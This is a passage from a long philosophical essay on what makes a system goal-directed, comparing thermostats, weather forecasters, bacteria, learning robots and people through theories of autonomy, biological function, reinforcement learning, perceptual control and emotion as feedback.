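Another definition comes from agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that studies what agents are in general. It defines an agent as a device that responds to the effects of its own actions and so moves its surroundings towards a target arrangement, and would do so in many different surroundings. A car that follows a stored list of turns reaches its destination only if the road is clear. A car that edges left whenever another vehicle comes too close on the right can handle some traffic, using a fixed rule like the thermostat's. A third car searches over simulated plans, as the planning controller did, and repeats the search every few seconds.

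The search is itself a feedback loop, because the car keeps adjusting a plan until the simulated result is good enough. Usually one part of the car estimates where the other vehicles are, and another part uses these estimates, which are the car's beliefs, to plan. Designers could do without these beliefs by storing every sensor reading and searching over explanations and plans together, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. This suggests that separate beliefs and plans, which Woodfield's core sense of a goal seems to need, may be a useful way to divide the work but not essential to pursuing a goal.

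A tree adapts without any search that biologists know of. It grows less where something blocks the light, replaces lost limbs, and sends its roots elsewhere when the water moves. No existing machine is as robust. A system can also search without having a goal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher quoted in the *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, gives the example of a program that searches for actions beginning with the letter A. Shah also doubts that having a goal requires search, since many people pursue goals without a stored objective to compare their actions against.

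Requiring many environments excludes the marble, which returns only if there is a bowl. A thermostat does only slightly better. With k = 1, it soon brings the room from the earlier example to about 18.6 degrees. In a smaller room that the same heater warms twice as fast, k is effectively 2, so the temperature swings more and more widely. Rainwater is harder to exclude because it finds low ground in almost any landscape, flows around obstacles, and fills a hollow until it spills over the edge. Its later movement even depends on the effects of its earlier movement.

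### The forecaster and the thermostat

A weather office fails nearly all of these conditions with respect to rain. If something disturbs the rain, the office does nothing to bring it about by another route. It publishes a 70 per cent chance because of its data, not because publishing that number tends to bring rain. It represents tomorrow's rain but does nothing to make that representation true. It meets only Nagel's independence requirement, since any forecast can occur with any weather, and that requirement was never meant to be sufficient.

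The office meets the criteria for goal-directedness much better when the goal is accuracy. If it refits its model after each error, it can recover from a poor starting model or a change in the climate, so it is plastic and persistent. It also meets Wright's condition, since it keeps an adjustment because the adjustment reduces the error. It improves the match between forecast and weather only by changing the forecast. A forecaster can therefore be passive towards the world and still pursue accuracy, although a model that no longer learns doesn't adjust itself even to become more accurate.

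The thermostat is plastic and persistent, and its variables are independent in Nagel's sense. It works in a limited range of rooms, and its dial represents a goal if the standard for representation is low. But it has no desires, and nothing in it adopted its response because the response worked. It meets Wright's condition only if the engineer's reasons for connecting it to a heater also explain why it turns the heater up tonight.

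## Whose goal is it when the cost function comes from outside?

A knife is for cutting because people make and use knives to cut things. Philosophers call this an extrinsic purpose, one that comes from a thing's maker or user. An intrinsic purpose comes from a thing's own activity, as when a plant turns its leaves to the light. If an engineer chooses a machine's cost function, the machine's goal seems extrinsic, like the knife's purpose. Several critics of cybernetics concluded that such a machine has no goal of its own and is not an agent.

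### Purpose on loan

The distinction goes back to Aristotle, and Immanuel Kant gave it its modern form in 1790. Nahas explains that Kant thought organisms and artefacts both have an intricate order that matter would be very unlikely to form by itself. But organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce, and each part of an organism is both a means and an end for the others. A tree's leaves feed its roots and its roots water its leaves, whereas the wheels of a watch don't make or repair one another.

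Hans Jonas, whose critique of cybernetics first appeared in 1953, pictured a pilot steering a ship. Most people would say that the purpose is the pilot's and that the ship is only a means. If an automatic steering device replaces the pilot, a cybernetician has to say that the purpose belongs to the whole assembly of sensors, rudder and hull. Jonas objected that a pilot holds a course for a further reason, such as getting home, which a description of inputs and outputs leaves out. Such a description fits better if the pilot is only following orders, but then the commander's purpose needs explaining. The explanation has to end with someone who has what Jonas called "ultimate concerns", which he traced to the need of every living thing to keep itself alive. A steering device has no such need, so it has no stake in where the ship goes.

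The chain of orders shows that not every purpose can come from someone else, but it doesn't show that only living things can have purposes of their own. Even a pilot under orders has the goal of reaching port, and will look for another route if ice blocks the usual one.

The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem held that feedback is only part of a living system, which can also create new reference values when its circumstances change. But a heating system with a timer also changes its reference value every night, following somebody's schedule. The important difference would therefore be whether the system has its own standard for choosing a new value.

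Nahas concludes from these critics that any goal must belong to an agent. If a thermostat's purpose comes from someone who wants a warm room, we can't use the thermostat to explain what wanting is. This seems right about thermostats, but it doesn't settle which systems are agents.

### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed three conditions that are each necessary for agency and together sufficient: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

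Individuality means an agent draws the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A gas in a bottle has no boundary of its own, and a desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. If an observer had to draw the boundary around every agent, somebody else would have to draw one around the observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress by building and repairing the membrane that separates it from the water outside.

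Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is the source of its activity. This can't simply mean supplying the energy, because that would again rule out the soaring bird. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in nearly the same way once they are in the air. The difference is that the diver's muscles changed the conditions for everything that followed. Barandiaran and colleagues express this in three equations, simplified here:

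dS/dt = F(S, E);  dE/dt = G(S, E);  Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each state affects how the other changes. The symbol p stands for a condition of this exchange, such as whether the diver's feet are on rock. In the third equation, which holds only for a limited time, the system's state can change p. The environment typically has no such equation. The three researchers admit that a modeller often has some choice about what to treat as a condition or as an ordinary variable.

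Normativity means that the agent acts according to a norm or goal and can fail to meet it. A planet can't fail to obey gravity, so its motion isn't normative. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and is the source of their tremor, but the tremor isn't directed at anything, so it isn't an action. The norm must also come from the system and not from someone watching. A kitten kept warm by its mother gets what its body requires, but it isn't acting, because the mother does the warming. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions, because it is an individual, it is the source of its movement, and it moves according to a norm of its own.

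Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system should not count as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, and their example is "optimization according to an externally fixed function". If they are right, a feedback loop with an external cost function is not enough for agency, however well the system performs.

Normativity is also the hardest condition to make precise. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) builds on the 2009 paper and defines entities, actions and perceptions mathematically, but it does not define the pursuit of a goal. Biehl's entities are patterns in which every part makes the other parts more probable, which is also true of soap bubbles.

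### Norms from self-maintenance

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a norm can come from the system itself, rather than from a designer or an observer, if the system has to act to go on existing. Such a system is a network of processes, each of which would run down without others in the network. Whatever the network needs to continue is good for it, and whatever would break it up is bad. An agent adjusts how it interacts with its environment in ways that help keep the network going.

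Dependence among processes doesn't seem to be enough, though. Evaporation, rain and rivers keep one another going, and hardly anyone thinks the water cycle has goals. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, therefore prefers an account by Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio based on constraints. A constraint is a structure that channels a flow of matter or energy without being used up by it, as a pipe channels water. In a cell, the membrane holds the enzymes together, and the enzymes help make the material that renews the membrane. Closure of constraints means that each constraint depends on others for its upkeep and helps maintain others. If the activity stops, the constraints decay and the system breaks down.

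As it swims, a bacterium such as *E. coli* senses whether the concentration of sugar is rising or falling. It tends to keep going if the concentration is rising, and soon tumbles and sets off in a random direction if the concentration is falling. The sugar provides energy to repair the parts the bacterium uses to sense and swim, so swimming the wrong way for long enough is a failure for the bacterium itself, whether or not anyone observes it.

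A thermostat arguably meets the asymmetry condition, because it changes how much heat flows into the room. But nothing in its own organisation makes 20 degrees the right temperature. A factory made its parts and boundary, and it will last about as long in a room at 8 degrees as in one at 20.

A cleaning robot that drives to its charger when its battery runs low is a harder case, because it stops working if it doesn't get there. Nave discusses a similar system, the control centre of the British electricity grid, which runs on the power it manages. An engineer has compared the centre to an organism. Nave replies that only the centre's activity depends on the supply of power. Its wires and transistors survive a blackout, so it can resume when the power returns. Likewise, the robot can work again if someone recharges it a month after its battery dies, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart.

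This is a real difference, but it is less clear that having goals depends on it. Embryologists freeze human embryos for years, and many of them resume development when thawed. A defender can say that an embryo needs constant upkeep whenever it is active, which the robot doesn't. Now suppose an engineer stores the robot's control program only in memory that goes blank when the power fails, so that a flat battery would erase it permanently. The robot still wouldn't make its own parts, so it wouldn't have closure of constraints, but its existence as a working robot would depend on reaching the charger. It would be strange if making a machine easier to destroy brought it closer to having goals of its own.

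Self-maintenance also doesn't explain some things that organisms plainly try to do. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and Pacific salmon die after they spawn. Nahas describes agents more broadly, as systems that pursue a particular way of life through many activities that fit together over the life cycle. This description covers the salmon, but it is harder to apply to a new kind of machine, because nobody knows what its way of life would be.

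A machine might also maintain something other than its body. Barandiaran and colleagues regard life as sufficient but not necessary for agency, since habits could in principle also form a self-sustaining network. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) consider this proposal for robots whose patterns of sensing and moving sustain themselves. Such patterns could supply norms without metabolism. However, a habit can sustain itself without benefiting whoever has it. Repetition helps keep nail-biting going, though many people who do it would like to stop. The norm would then belong to the habit, and not obviously to the person or the robot.

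### Evolution, parents and employers

Natural selection is a problem for the claim that a goal from outside can't be a system's own, because the claim implies that no organism has goals of its own. A bacterium doesn't choose to swim towards sugar; it inherited the machinery for doing so from ancestors that left more descendants because of it. If there is a cost function here, it concerns reproductive success, which no bacterium calculates.

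One answer is that an engineer wants the robot to clean floors, but natural selection has no wants, so the goal of eating can only be the bacterium's. Oddly, this implies that an exact copy of the robot that came about by chance would have goals the factory's robot lacks, merely because nobody had wanted it to clean. But other people's plans for someone don't normally rule out that person's own goals. For example, a couple may have a child so that someone will take over the farm, and the child may grow up wanting to take it over.

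Autonomy theorists say that the bacterium's norms depend on how it is organised now, which is a better answer. They have good reason not to appeal to selection, as Nahas shows in discussing Mayr's evolved genetic program. If a mutation changes the program, the organism carries out its new instructions correctly, even when they kill it. To call this a malfunction, Mayr would have to appeal to what natural selection had "written" before, and the purpose would again come from outside the organism.

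But if only present organisation counts, an engineer's part in a robot's history can't by itself disqualify the robot. The objection has to be that the robot is organised in the wrong way, which needs a separate argument.

People also get goals from other people. A courier delivers parcels because her employer tells her to, but she is still pursuing a goal when she finds a way around a closed road. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that social norms may originate outside a person, provided that the person internalises them, acts on them, and is affected by success or failure.

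This concession weakens their case against external cost functions. A learning robot acts on the reward its designers chose, and success and failure change what it does next. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the consequences must matter to the robot's continued activity, as losing her job would matter to the courier. The courier also has other goals, such as paying her rent, and she can resign if the job stops serving them. A robot with a single reward has nothing to weigh that reward against. These differences are important, but they may show only that the courier has more goals than the robot and more freedom to revise them, not that the robot has no goals.

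### Goals from a history of learning

Another account of how machines could have goals without being alive starts from theories of biological function. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers hold that a heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping it. That history also determines what counts as failure, so a heart that can't pump is malfunctioning whatever anyone thinks about it. But a heart isn't an agent, so having a goal must require more than having a function.

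Fred Dretske argued that action requires learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the view with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system already occurs when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at a few, they taste good, and the state comes to cause pecking. Dretske counts the pecking as an action because the bird learned this connection, and learned it because the state occurs when red pellets are in view. He doesn't count the changing flower colour of the scarlet gilia, a plant that responds this way at the height of summer, because evolution set up the response. He also excludes a thermostat's responses, because an engineer set them up. Daniel Dennett asked why learning should count when evolution and design don't. Butlin accepts Dretske's requirement but concedes that it needs more defence.

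Butlin thinks Dretske's test is still too easy to pass. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned from labelled pictures to sort images into 1,000 categories. Certain patterns of activity in it came to cause the answer "panda" because they tended to occur when the picture showed a panda, as Dretske requires. But AlexNet doesn't pursue anything. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training only compared each answer with the correct one.

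In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system can learn to do something for the sake of what it makes possible later. Suppose a cleaning robot in a hallway can sweep up some dust for a reward of 1, which ends the run. Or it can go to a doorway for no reward, and from there dock with its charger for a reward of 10. In a common method called Q-learning, the robot keeps an estimate of the total reward that will follow each action. After each step it moves the estimate for the action it has just taken towards

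reward received + γ × best estimate for the next step

where γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. With enough practice, the estimate for docking approaches 10, and the estimate for going to the doorway approaches 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sweeping stays at 1. The robot therefore learns to go to the doorway, although that step has never earned it anything.

Butlin proposes that agents are systems whose outputs result from learning that is sensitive to this kind of instrumental value. The designers still choose the reward, but the goal belongs to the whole robot, because the robot's history of acting and receiving feedback explains what it does. The robot would still be an agent if engineers later switched off its learning. A second network trained to copy its choices from labelled examples would not be an agent, even if it behaved identically. A planner whose programmer supplied its model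 would not be one either, so the planning controller is excluded. A later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), argues that reinforcement learning systems that use a model to look ahead can even act for reasons, in a reasonable sense of the phrase.

On this view, whether the thermostat with the tuned k is an agent seems to depend on where the program that chose k ran, which is hard to believe. The program compared whole runs, in which the heat at each step affected the next temperature, and that resembles learning from instrumental value. If it ran inside the thermostat, Butlin's definition seems to make the thermostat an agent, but if it ran on the engineer's laptop, the learning arguably wasn't the thermostat's.

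Butlin also accepts that if chance assembled a perfect replica of an adult human in a swamp, the replica would not be an agent at first. Yet it would walk home and make dinner just as the original would. A system's history may explain how it came to have its dispositions, but we need to know only the dispositions to predict what it will do next.

### Origin, computation and benefit

Calling a goal "external" can mean that it came from outside the system, that something outside the system computes it, or that someone else gains when the system achieves it. A few of the cases show that a goal can be external in one of these senses but not another.

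| System | Where the goal came from | Where it is computed now | Who gains if it is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned thermostat | An engineer | Nowhere, since only the tuning program used the cost function | People in the room |
| Planning controller | An engineer | In the controller, at every step | People in the room |
| Robot that learned to dock | The designers' reward | In the robot, as stored estimates of reward | The owner, and perhaps the robot |
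| Bacterium | Natural selection | Nowhere, although its sensors guide its swimming | The bacterium |
| Courier | An employer | In the courier's own planning | The employer, the customer and the courier |

Coming from outside is the weakest reason to deny that a goal is a system's own. The bacterium and the courier both got their goals from outside, and few people who accept that bacteria have goals would change their minds because those goals came from evolution.

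Where a cost function is computed matters more for what a system will do than where the function came from, because only a system that uses its cost function, like the planning controller, behaves differently when someone edits that function. But the bacterium has no cost function to edit, so if bacteria are agents, computing one can't be necessary for agency.

Jonas's complaint is strongest when it is about who benefits. Nothing is good or bad for a thermostat or for Bedau's whirlpool, but a lack of sugar is bad for the bacterium. Some theorists trace what is good or bad for an animal to the regulation of its body, which its emotions may help to guide. To decide whether a machine has interests, we need to know whether anything can be good or bad for it in this way.

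Still, gaining from an outcome is different from having it as a goal. The kitten gains from its mother's warmth without acting to get it. Someone who leaves money to a hospital in their will has a goal that is met only after they die, when they can no longer benefit from it.

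## Do emotions serve as an agent's feedback signal?

In a thermostat, the error signal is a voltage or the bend of a metal strip. Several psychologists have proposed that feelings do a similar job in people, by registering how far things are from where they should be and adjusting behaviour in response. If they are right, emotion might explain how an organism can have a cost function that nobody outside it supplied.

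### Controlling a perception

William Powers set out perceptual control theory in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). He held that organisms vary their movements to keep certain perceptions near reference values. *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) gives the example of someone holding an umbrella on a windy day. The wind and the arm both act on the umbrella's angle, and the person corrects the angle they perceive, so their arm muscles pull harder whenever the wind blows harder. An observer might think that the wind makes the muscles contract, but the correlation disappears if the person stops trying to hold the umbrella straight, even though the wind is as strong as before.

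On this theory, the thermostat with a candle under its sensor succeeded, because it controls its own reading and not the room's temperature. This settles what the thermostat's goal is, but the theory fits people less well. A mother who wants her children to be safe would refuse a drug that made her believe they were safe whatever happened to them. A defender of Powers could say that she also wants to perceive herself as undeceived, which conflicts with taking the drug. Still, her reason for refusing seems to be about the children and not her own perceptions.

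Powers arranged control loops in a hierarchy, in which a higher loop acts by changing the reference value of a lower one. For example, a reflex pulls the hand away from anything too hot. Someone carrying a hot cup holds on because a higher loop, which keeps the cup from falling, raises the amount of heat needed to trigger the reflex. A still higher loop may be keeping them from embarrassing themselves in front of guests. The higher loop can't send commands directly to the muscles, because the lower loop would cancel the resulting movement as a disturbance.

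Yin puts what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called essential variables at the top of the hierarchy. These variables, such as blood sugar and body temperature, must stay within limits for the organism to survive. Powers also used them to explain learning, proposing that persistent errors in these variables cause random changes in other control loops until the errors shrink. But a person need not feel any of these errors. Charles Carver and Michael Scheier gave feeling a separate role in the theory.

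### A second loop for speed

In *Origins and Functions of Positive and Negative Affect* (1990), Carver and Scheier proposed that people pursue goals with two feedback loops. The first compares the present situation with the goal and works to reduce the distance between them. The second tracks how fast that distance is shrinking and compares this rate with an expected one. Affect, the felt goodness or badness of a state, is the second loop's error signal.

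Suppose a writer has ten days to finish a twenty-page chapter, or two pages a day. She writes three on the first day. The first loop keeps her writing because she has seventeen pages left, but the second loop registers 3 − 2 = +1, so she feels good. She eases off and writes one page the next day, which puts her back on schedule with sixteen to go. Another writer, who has finished fifteen of his twenty pages but wrote only one today, feels worse than she did on her first day, even though he is much closer to finishing.

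Carver and Scheier also distinguished positive reference values, which a person tries to approach, from negative ones, which a person tries to avoid (described in Higgins, 1998). With a negative value, the first loop acts to increase the person's distance from it, and getting away faster than expected brings relief.

Surprisingly, Carver and Scheier's theory implies that feeling good should reduce effort. A control loop corrects errors in both directions, so a writer who is ahead of schedule should slow down, and her good feeling should fade as she does. By contrast, Fredrickson (2001) reports that many theorists connect positive affect with approaching things or carrying on with an activity, and cites Carver and Scheier's own paper for the second idea.

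Carver (2003) argued that this makes sense for anyone with more than one goal. Following the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, he treated negative affect as a signal that a goal needs higher priority. Positive affect signals that the goal can wait, so the writer who is a page ahead can use the time to see a dentist.

### Do people coast?

Carver called this easing off "coasting", and tested it with Fulford, Johnson and colleagues in *Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit* (2010). Twenty-four adults, half of whom had bipolar disorder in remission, each named three goals, such as eating two healthy meals a day. Three times a day for 21 days, they used scales from 0 to 4 to rate their recent effort and progress towards each goal, and the progress they expected by the next report. Effort in the next period fell by 0.34 points for each point by which progress exceeded expectation,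 and rose by 0.25 points for each point by which progress fell short.

The participants without bipolar disorder coasted more, with a drop of 0.50 points compared with 0.19 for those with the disorder. Fulford and colleagues had predicted this difference, on the theory that mania can develop when someone doesn't ease off after a success.

The sample was small, and participants rated themselves. A more serious problem is that the researchers used the period of surprisingly good progress as the baseline for measuring the change in effort. Someone who happened to work unusually hard one morning would probably make more progress than expected, and would probably return to normal effort in the afternoon, with or without a loop that tracks speed. The analysis also used ratings of progress, not feelings.

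Seo and Patall did measure feelings, tracking college students for five or fourteen days in research described on the website of SPSP, a society of social psychologists. Students who felt good about their academic progress tended to spend less time on their goals the next day, and those who felt bad tended to spend more. Pride was the positive emotion most closely linked to spending less time. But here too, a long day of study could explain both the pride and the shorter study time the next day.

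*On the mechanics of goal striving* avoided this problem by randomly assigning feedback about progress. Participants judged whether strings of letters were words, and could earn a bonus by giving a certain number of correct answers and a certain number of fast ones. They received the feedback halfway through. Those whose progress towards one goal seemed unexpectedly fast eased off on it and shifted towards the other. This is the best evidence for coasting, although it comes from a short task in which people had little reason beyond the bonus to care about the goals.

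Other results fit Carver and Scheier's theory less well. In *How Psychological and Behavioral Team States Change during Positive and Negative Momentum*, pairs of rowers raced a virtual opponent on rowing machines. Teams pulling ahead showed only a short dip in effort that looked like coasting, then a final burst. Teams falling behind reduced their effort more steeply, although the theory predicts that they would push harder. Carver and Scheier could reply that people give up once they expect to fail. Many people do, but the theory then needs to predict when trying harder will turn into giving up.

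In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) gave people three sets of seven tokens to collect. Only finished sets earned points, but players kept their tokens if they switched to another set. The chance of drawing each kind of token changed every thirty rounds. Suppose a player has five of seven cat tokens when the chance of drawing another falls to 0.2 and the chance of drawing a hat token rises to 0.8. Completing the cats will take ten rounds on average, and completing a new set of hats about nine. When past progress and current chances favored different sets, people preferred the set on which they had made the most progress, and they chose it more often than a program that always picked the set it could finish soonest.

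Players chose which goal to pursue, not how hard to work, so this doesn't test coasting directly. Sticking with a stalled set could even be the extra effort that Carver and Scheier expect from someone who has fallen behind. But if fast progress frees people to turn to something else, it is odd that players stuck so firmly with goals they had already made progress on. People do seem to coast sometimes, but the evidence doesn't show that good progress has the single fixed effect on effort that a simple controller would require.

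### Before or after the act

Roy Baumeister, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2007) also treat emotion as feedback, but on a longer timescale. In *How Emotion Shapes Behavior*, they argue that conscious emotion seldom causes behaviour directly and mainly helps people learn from their actions. For example, someone who forgets a friend's birthday feels guilty and goes over what went wrong. The next year, a faint unpleasant feeling is enough to make them buy a card. Baumeister and colleagues distinguish such quick, simple feelings from full emotions, which they think develop too slowly to guide most actions. People also choose actions based on the emotions they expect to feel afterwards.

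Some of their evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave people a harmless pill and told them it would freeze their mood for a while. In a 1984 experiment, sad participants helped others more than participants in a neutral mood did, except when they believed the pill had frozen their mood. In a 2001 experiment, angry participants who had read that venting anger would make them feel better behaved aggressively, but not if they believed that nothing could change how they felt. The participants seem to have acted in order to feel better. If sadness or anger had directly caused their behavior, the pill should have made no difference, since it left the emotion in place.

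The people in these experiments had time to think about what they were doing. The psychologist Nico Frijda argued that an emotion is a change in readiness to act, which takes priority over whatever the person was doing. In *Do Emotions Cause Actions, and If So How?* (2017), the philosopher Andrea Scarantino defends a similar view. Baumeister and colleagues had objected that emotions are not specific enough to cause actions, since a frightened person may run, hide, freeze or fight. But fear could set the goal of reaching safety and leave the means open. In Powers's hierarchy, a higher loop likewise changes a lower loop's goal without specifying a movement.

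Animals also respond to emotional events faster than the guilt example suggests. *Escalating frustration* describes Abram Amsel's experiments with rats that usually found food at the end of one runway before going down a second. When the food was missing, they ran faster down the second runway. Being less hungry after eating doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, because in a later experiment, rats that had never found food in the first runway ran more slowly than those that had come to expect it. The missing reward seems to have energised whatever the rats did next, which is hard to describe as reflection on past conduct.

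An emotion could both prompt immediate action and guide learning. Fear can make someone jump back from a snake and avoid long grass for the rest of the summer. *Functions, Creatures, Learning, Emotion* (Petersen, 2004) offers a simple model of how emotions guide learning. A creature represents how things are and how it wants them to be, and an emotion reflects how well the two match. A good match strengthens whatever led to it, and a bad match weakens it. A deceived creature can therefore be happy, because its desires only have to seem satisfied. Petersen also counts a thermostat as a minimal creature, but it can't learn, so it has no emotions in this sense.

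### Reward from inside the body

Petersen's model doesn't explain why a creature wants one thing and not another. For basic needs, part of the answer is homeostasis, the process that keeps conditions in the body, such as temperature, within limits. When blood pressure rises, for example, sensors in the arteries of the neck signal the brainstem, which slows the heart.

A body that corrected errors only after they occurred would often respond too late. In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the word "allostasis" for regulation that anticipates the body's needs. Yin describes experiments in which rats repeatedly received glucose in the stomach after a signal. Their bodies began to lower blood sugar at the signal, before the glucose could raise it.

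Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) combined homeostasis with reinforcement learning. Their model treats the state of the body as a point in a space, with one dimension for each regulated variable. The distance D from the ideal point measures how badly off the animal is:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present level of the first variable and h₁* is its reference value, and the modeller chooses the exponents n and m. An outcome's reward is the amount by which it reduces the distance:

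reward = D before − D after

If n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 3 units short of food but has enough water has D = √(3⁴) = 9. Eating one unit reduces D to 4, a reward of 5. A second unit brings a reward of 3, and a third brings a reward of 1. A fourth takes the animal past its reference value and brings a reward of −1.

If the animal is also 4 units short of water, D starts at about 18.4. Eating one unit of food is now worth only about 1.9, and drinking one unit of water is worth about 5.6. The animal will drink first, although the model has no rule that puts water before food.

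The same formula can produce allostasis. Keramati and Gutkin simulated experiments in which rats received alcohol, which cools the body, after a signal. The rats learned to warm themselves at the signal. This moves their temperature away from the reference value at first but makes the later deviation smaller. Suppose the alcohol will lower a rat's temperature by 3 units. A rat that first warms itself by 1 unit has a D of 1 and then 4, while a rat that does nothing has a D of 0 and then 9.

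Keramati and Gutkin proved that the two aims coincide in general, so long as later rewards count for less than earlier ones. If γ is the discount factor, a number below 1, the total discounted reward is

D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting distance D₀ is fixed, so an animal that collects as much reward as possible also keeps its later distances as small as possible.

Nutrients take a while to reach the blood, so an animal that learns from a meal has to estimate how the meal will affect its body. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that taste supplies the estimate. This would explain why rats will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. It also means that the reward, like a thermostat's reading, can misrepresent the condition it is supposed to track.

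The model shows how a body can supply a cost function without anyone choosing a task for it, but not that every system using the formula has a cost function of its own. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulated rat, h₁ is a number in a program, and the researchers picked its reference value, much as the designers of the worm-hunting bird picked its reward. The formula is the same for a real rat, but a real rat dies if D gets too large.

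### Vulnerable machines

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio observe that engineers usually build robots to be sturdy, so very little can go wrong for them. They propose building robots from soft, sensor-filled materials that heat or a puncture could damage. These robots would learn to keep their own bodies in working order. Man and Damasio think the robots' signals about their own condition could come to resemble feelings, and that the robots would evaluate everything else by its effects on that condition.

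This is a proposal, not a result. A sceptic could say that a controller that protects a soft skin only regulates damage the way a thermostat regulates temperature. The idea is more interesting because many different events would affect the same body. The cleaning robot with a low battery had one bodily need, which was separate from its reward for sweeping. A robot that could also overheat, tear or dry out would have to weigh these dangers against one another and against its work, so it would need a common scale such as D. It is harder to say whether its position on that scale would matter to the robot or feel like anything.

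### Following the better feeling

The psychologist Amitai Shenhav goes further, proposing that feeling is the common scale for everything people do. According to his affective gradient hypothesis, people represent a few situations they might soon be in and how each would feel, then act to approach the better ones and avoid the worse ones. At a seminar reported in *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026), Shenhav compared this to how self-driving cars plan by looking a short way ahead, acting, and then looking again. The planning controller in the earlier example worked similarly, but used predicted temperatures instead of predicted feelings.

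Shenhav thinks people don't first select a goal and then look for ways to reach it. For example, someone at a dull talk might think of walking out, imagine how embarrassing it would be, and stay, without having a standing goal of staying. One of his students asked people to list their goals for the coming day and say how they would feel about the results of completing or not completing each one. The bad feelings people expected from not completing a goal predicted what they pursued better than the good feelings they expected from completing it. This agrees with Baumeister's view that people act for the sake of anticipated emotions.

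His main argument for a single scale is that separate ones would need some inner judge to choose between them, but conflicts can end without a judge. If a heater and an air conditioner in the same room have different set points, the stronger one determines the temperature. The result is wasteful, which may be a good reason for a brain to use one scale, but it doesn't prove that brains do.

The hypothesis is also hard to refute if the strongest feeling is defined as whichever one the person acts on. A frightened soldier who stays at his post must then be more afraid of shame than of danger. The student's study avoids this problem by measuring the expected feelings separately from the choice. People also have goals whose success they will never feel, such as the bequest to a hospital. Shenhav could say that the donor looks forward to the satisfaction of signing the will, though most donors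 would say they were thinking of the patients.

At the seminar, Eli Sennesh pointed out that affect has no best value set in advance, and Shenhav agreed. One feeling can be better than another without either being the target. In that case, affect is not an error signal like a thermostat's, because there is no reference value to compare it with.

In Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, by contrast, the target is essential. Berg identifies the felt quality of an experience with "goal-relative prediction error", a measure of whether things are going better or worse than expected with respect to a goal. Cool water feels pleasant to someone who is overheated and unpleasant to someone who is chilled, just as Keramati and Gutkin's formula would suggest. In reinforcement learning, the usual error is

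δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received and V is the total reward that the system expects from its old state s or its new state s′. This is close to Carver and Scheier's idea. Keramati and Gutkin's reward is the distance closed in one step, and subtracting what the system expected gives something like the writer's three pages minus two.

But Berg also says that a fully expected penalty can feel bad because it still thwarts a goal. In that case δ is zero. A writer who correctly expects to finish only one page has made no prediction error but may still be miserable about the deadline. Feelings seem to depend on comparisons with both what a person wants and what they expect, and one number can't always represent both comparisons. Carver and Scheier's "expected rate", which Fulford and colleagues describe as expected or intended progress, is ambiguous in the same way.

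Berg argues that learning needs an error with a direction, better or worse, and that this direction is itself a feeling, just as heat is the motion of molecules. On this view, a thermostat has no feelings because it evaluates the temperature but doesn't learn. The evidence comes mainly from brains, where damage to an area that evaluates the state of the body also dulls feeling. This shows that evaluation and feeling are closely connected in creatures that have both, but it can't show that evaluation is enough for feeling in a program.

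Even if Berg is right about feeling, the theory doesn't separate agents from passive predictors. A weather office that refits its model after each mistake also uses an error with a direction, and Berg explicitly includes this kind of learning. The office's model would then have feelings about its forecasts, even though it only predicts the weather and doesn't act to change it.

### Why sweating is not an action

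Feedback that serves a living body is not enough for action. When the body gets too hot, its glands release sweat, which cools the skin as it evaporates. This process meets many of the conditions that might seem to make a feedback loop an agent: it has a reference value, the organism inherited it and depends on it, and keeping cool is good for the organism. But sweating is not an action in the way that opening a window is.

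*The Engineering of Purpose* recounts that the physiologist Walter Cannon divided the nervous system into a part that regulates the inside of the body and a part that moves the limbs. This division doesn't quite explain the difference between purposeful and automatic action, because shivering uses many of the same muscles as walking but is involuntary unless someone is faking it.

Yin's explanation depends on what the loop can do when its usual response stops working. If an experimenter arranged for sweating to heat the room, a person's glands would go on sweating, because "too hot" can only make them produce more sweat. But the same discomfort can also lead the person to walk out. Similarly, someone who finds that a door won't push open soon tries pulling it. Some behaviour lies in between. Pigeons that have learned that a lit key means food keep pecking at it for some time even when every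 peck cancels the food.

Emotion might help explain this flexibility by ranking competing goals. Being too hot, being hungry and being late for work have little in common, but all feel bad, and a person may deal first with whichever feels worst. Ranking alone doesn't make a system an agent, though. A dehydrated body sweats less, giving up some cooling to save water, but neither sweating nor this trade-off is an action.

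Being able to change its reference value doesn't make a system an agent either. During a fever, the body raises its own target temperature, and the patient shivers until they reach it. People's goals also change in response to their performance. Theobald (2025) reviewed 28 studies and found that people raise their goals after success and lower them after failure, and that they adjust them more when the gap between goal and performance is larger (a correlation of 0.51). But an engineer could easily build a thermostat that lowers its target by a degree after each night it fails to reach it.

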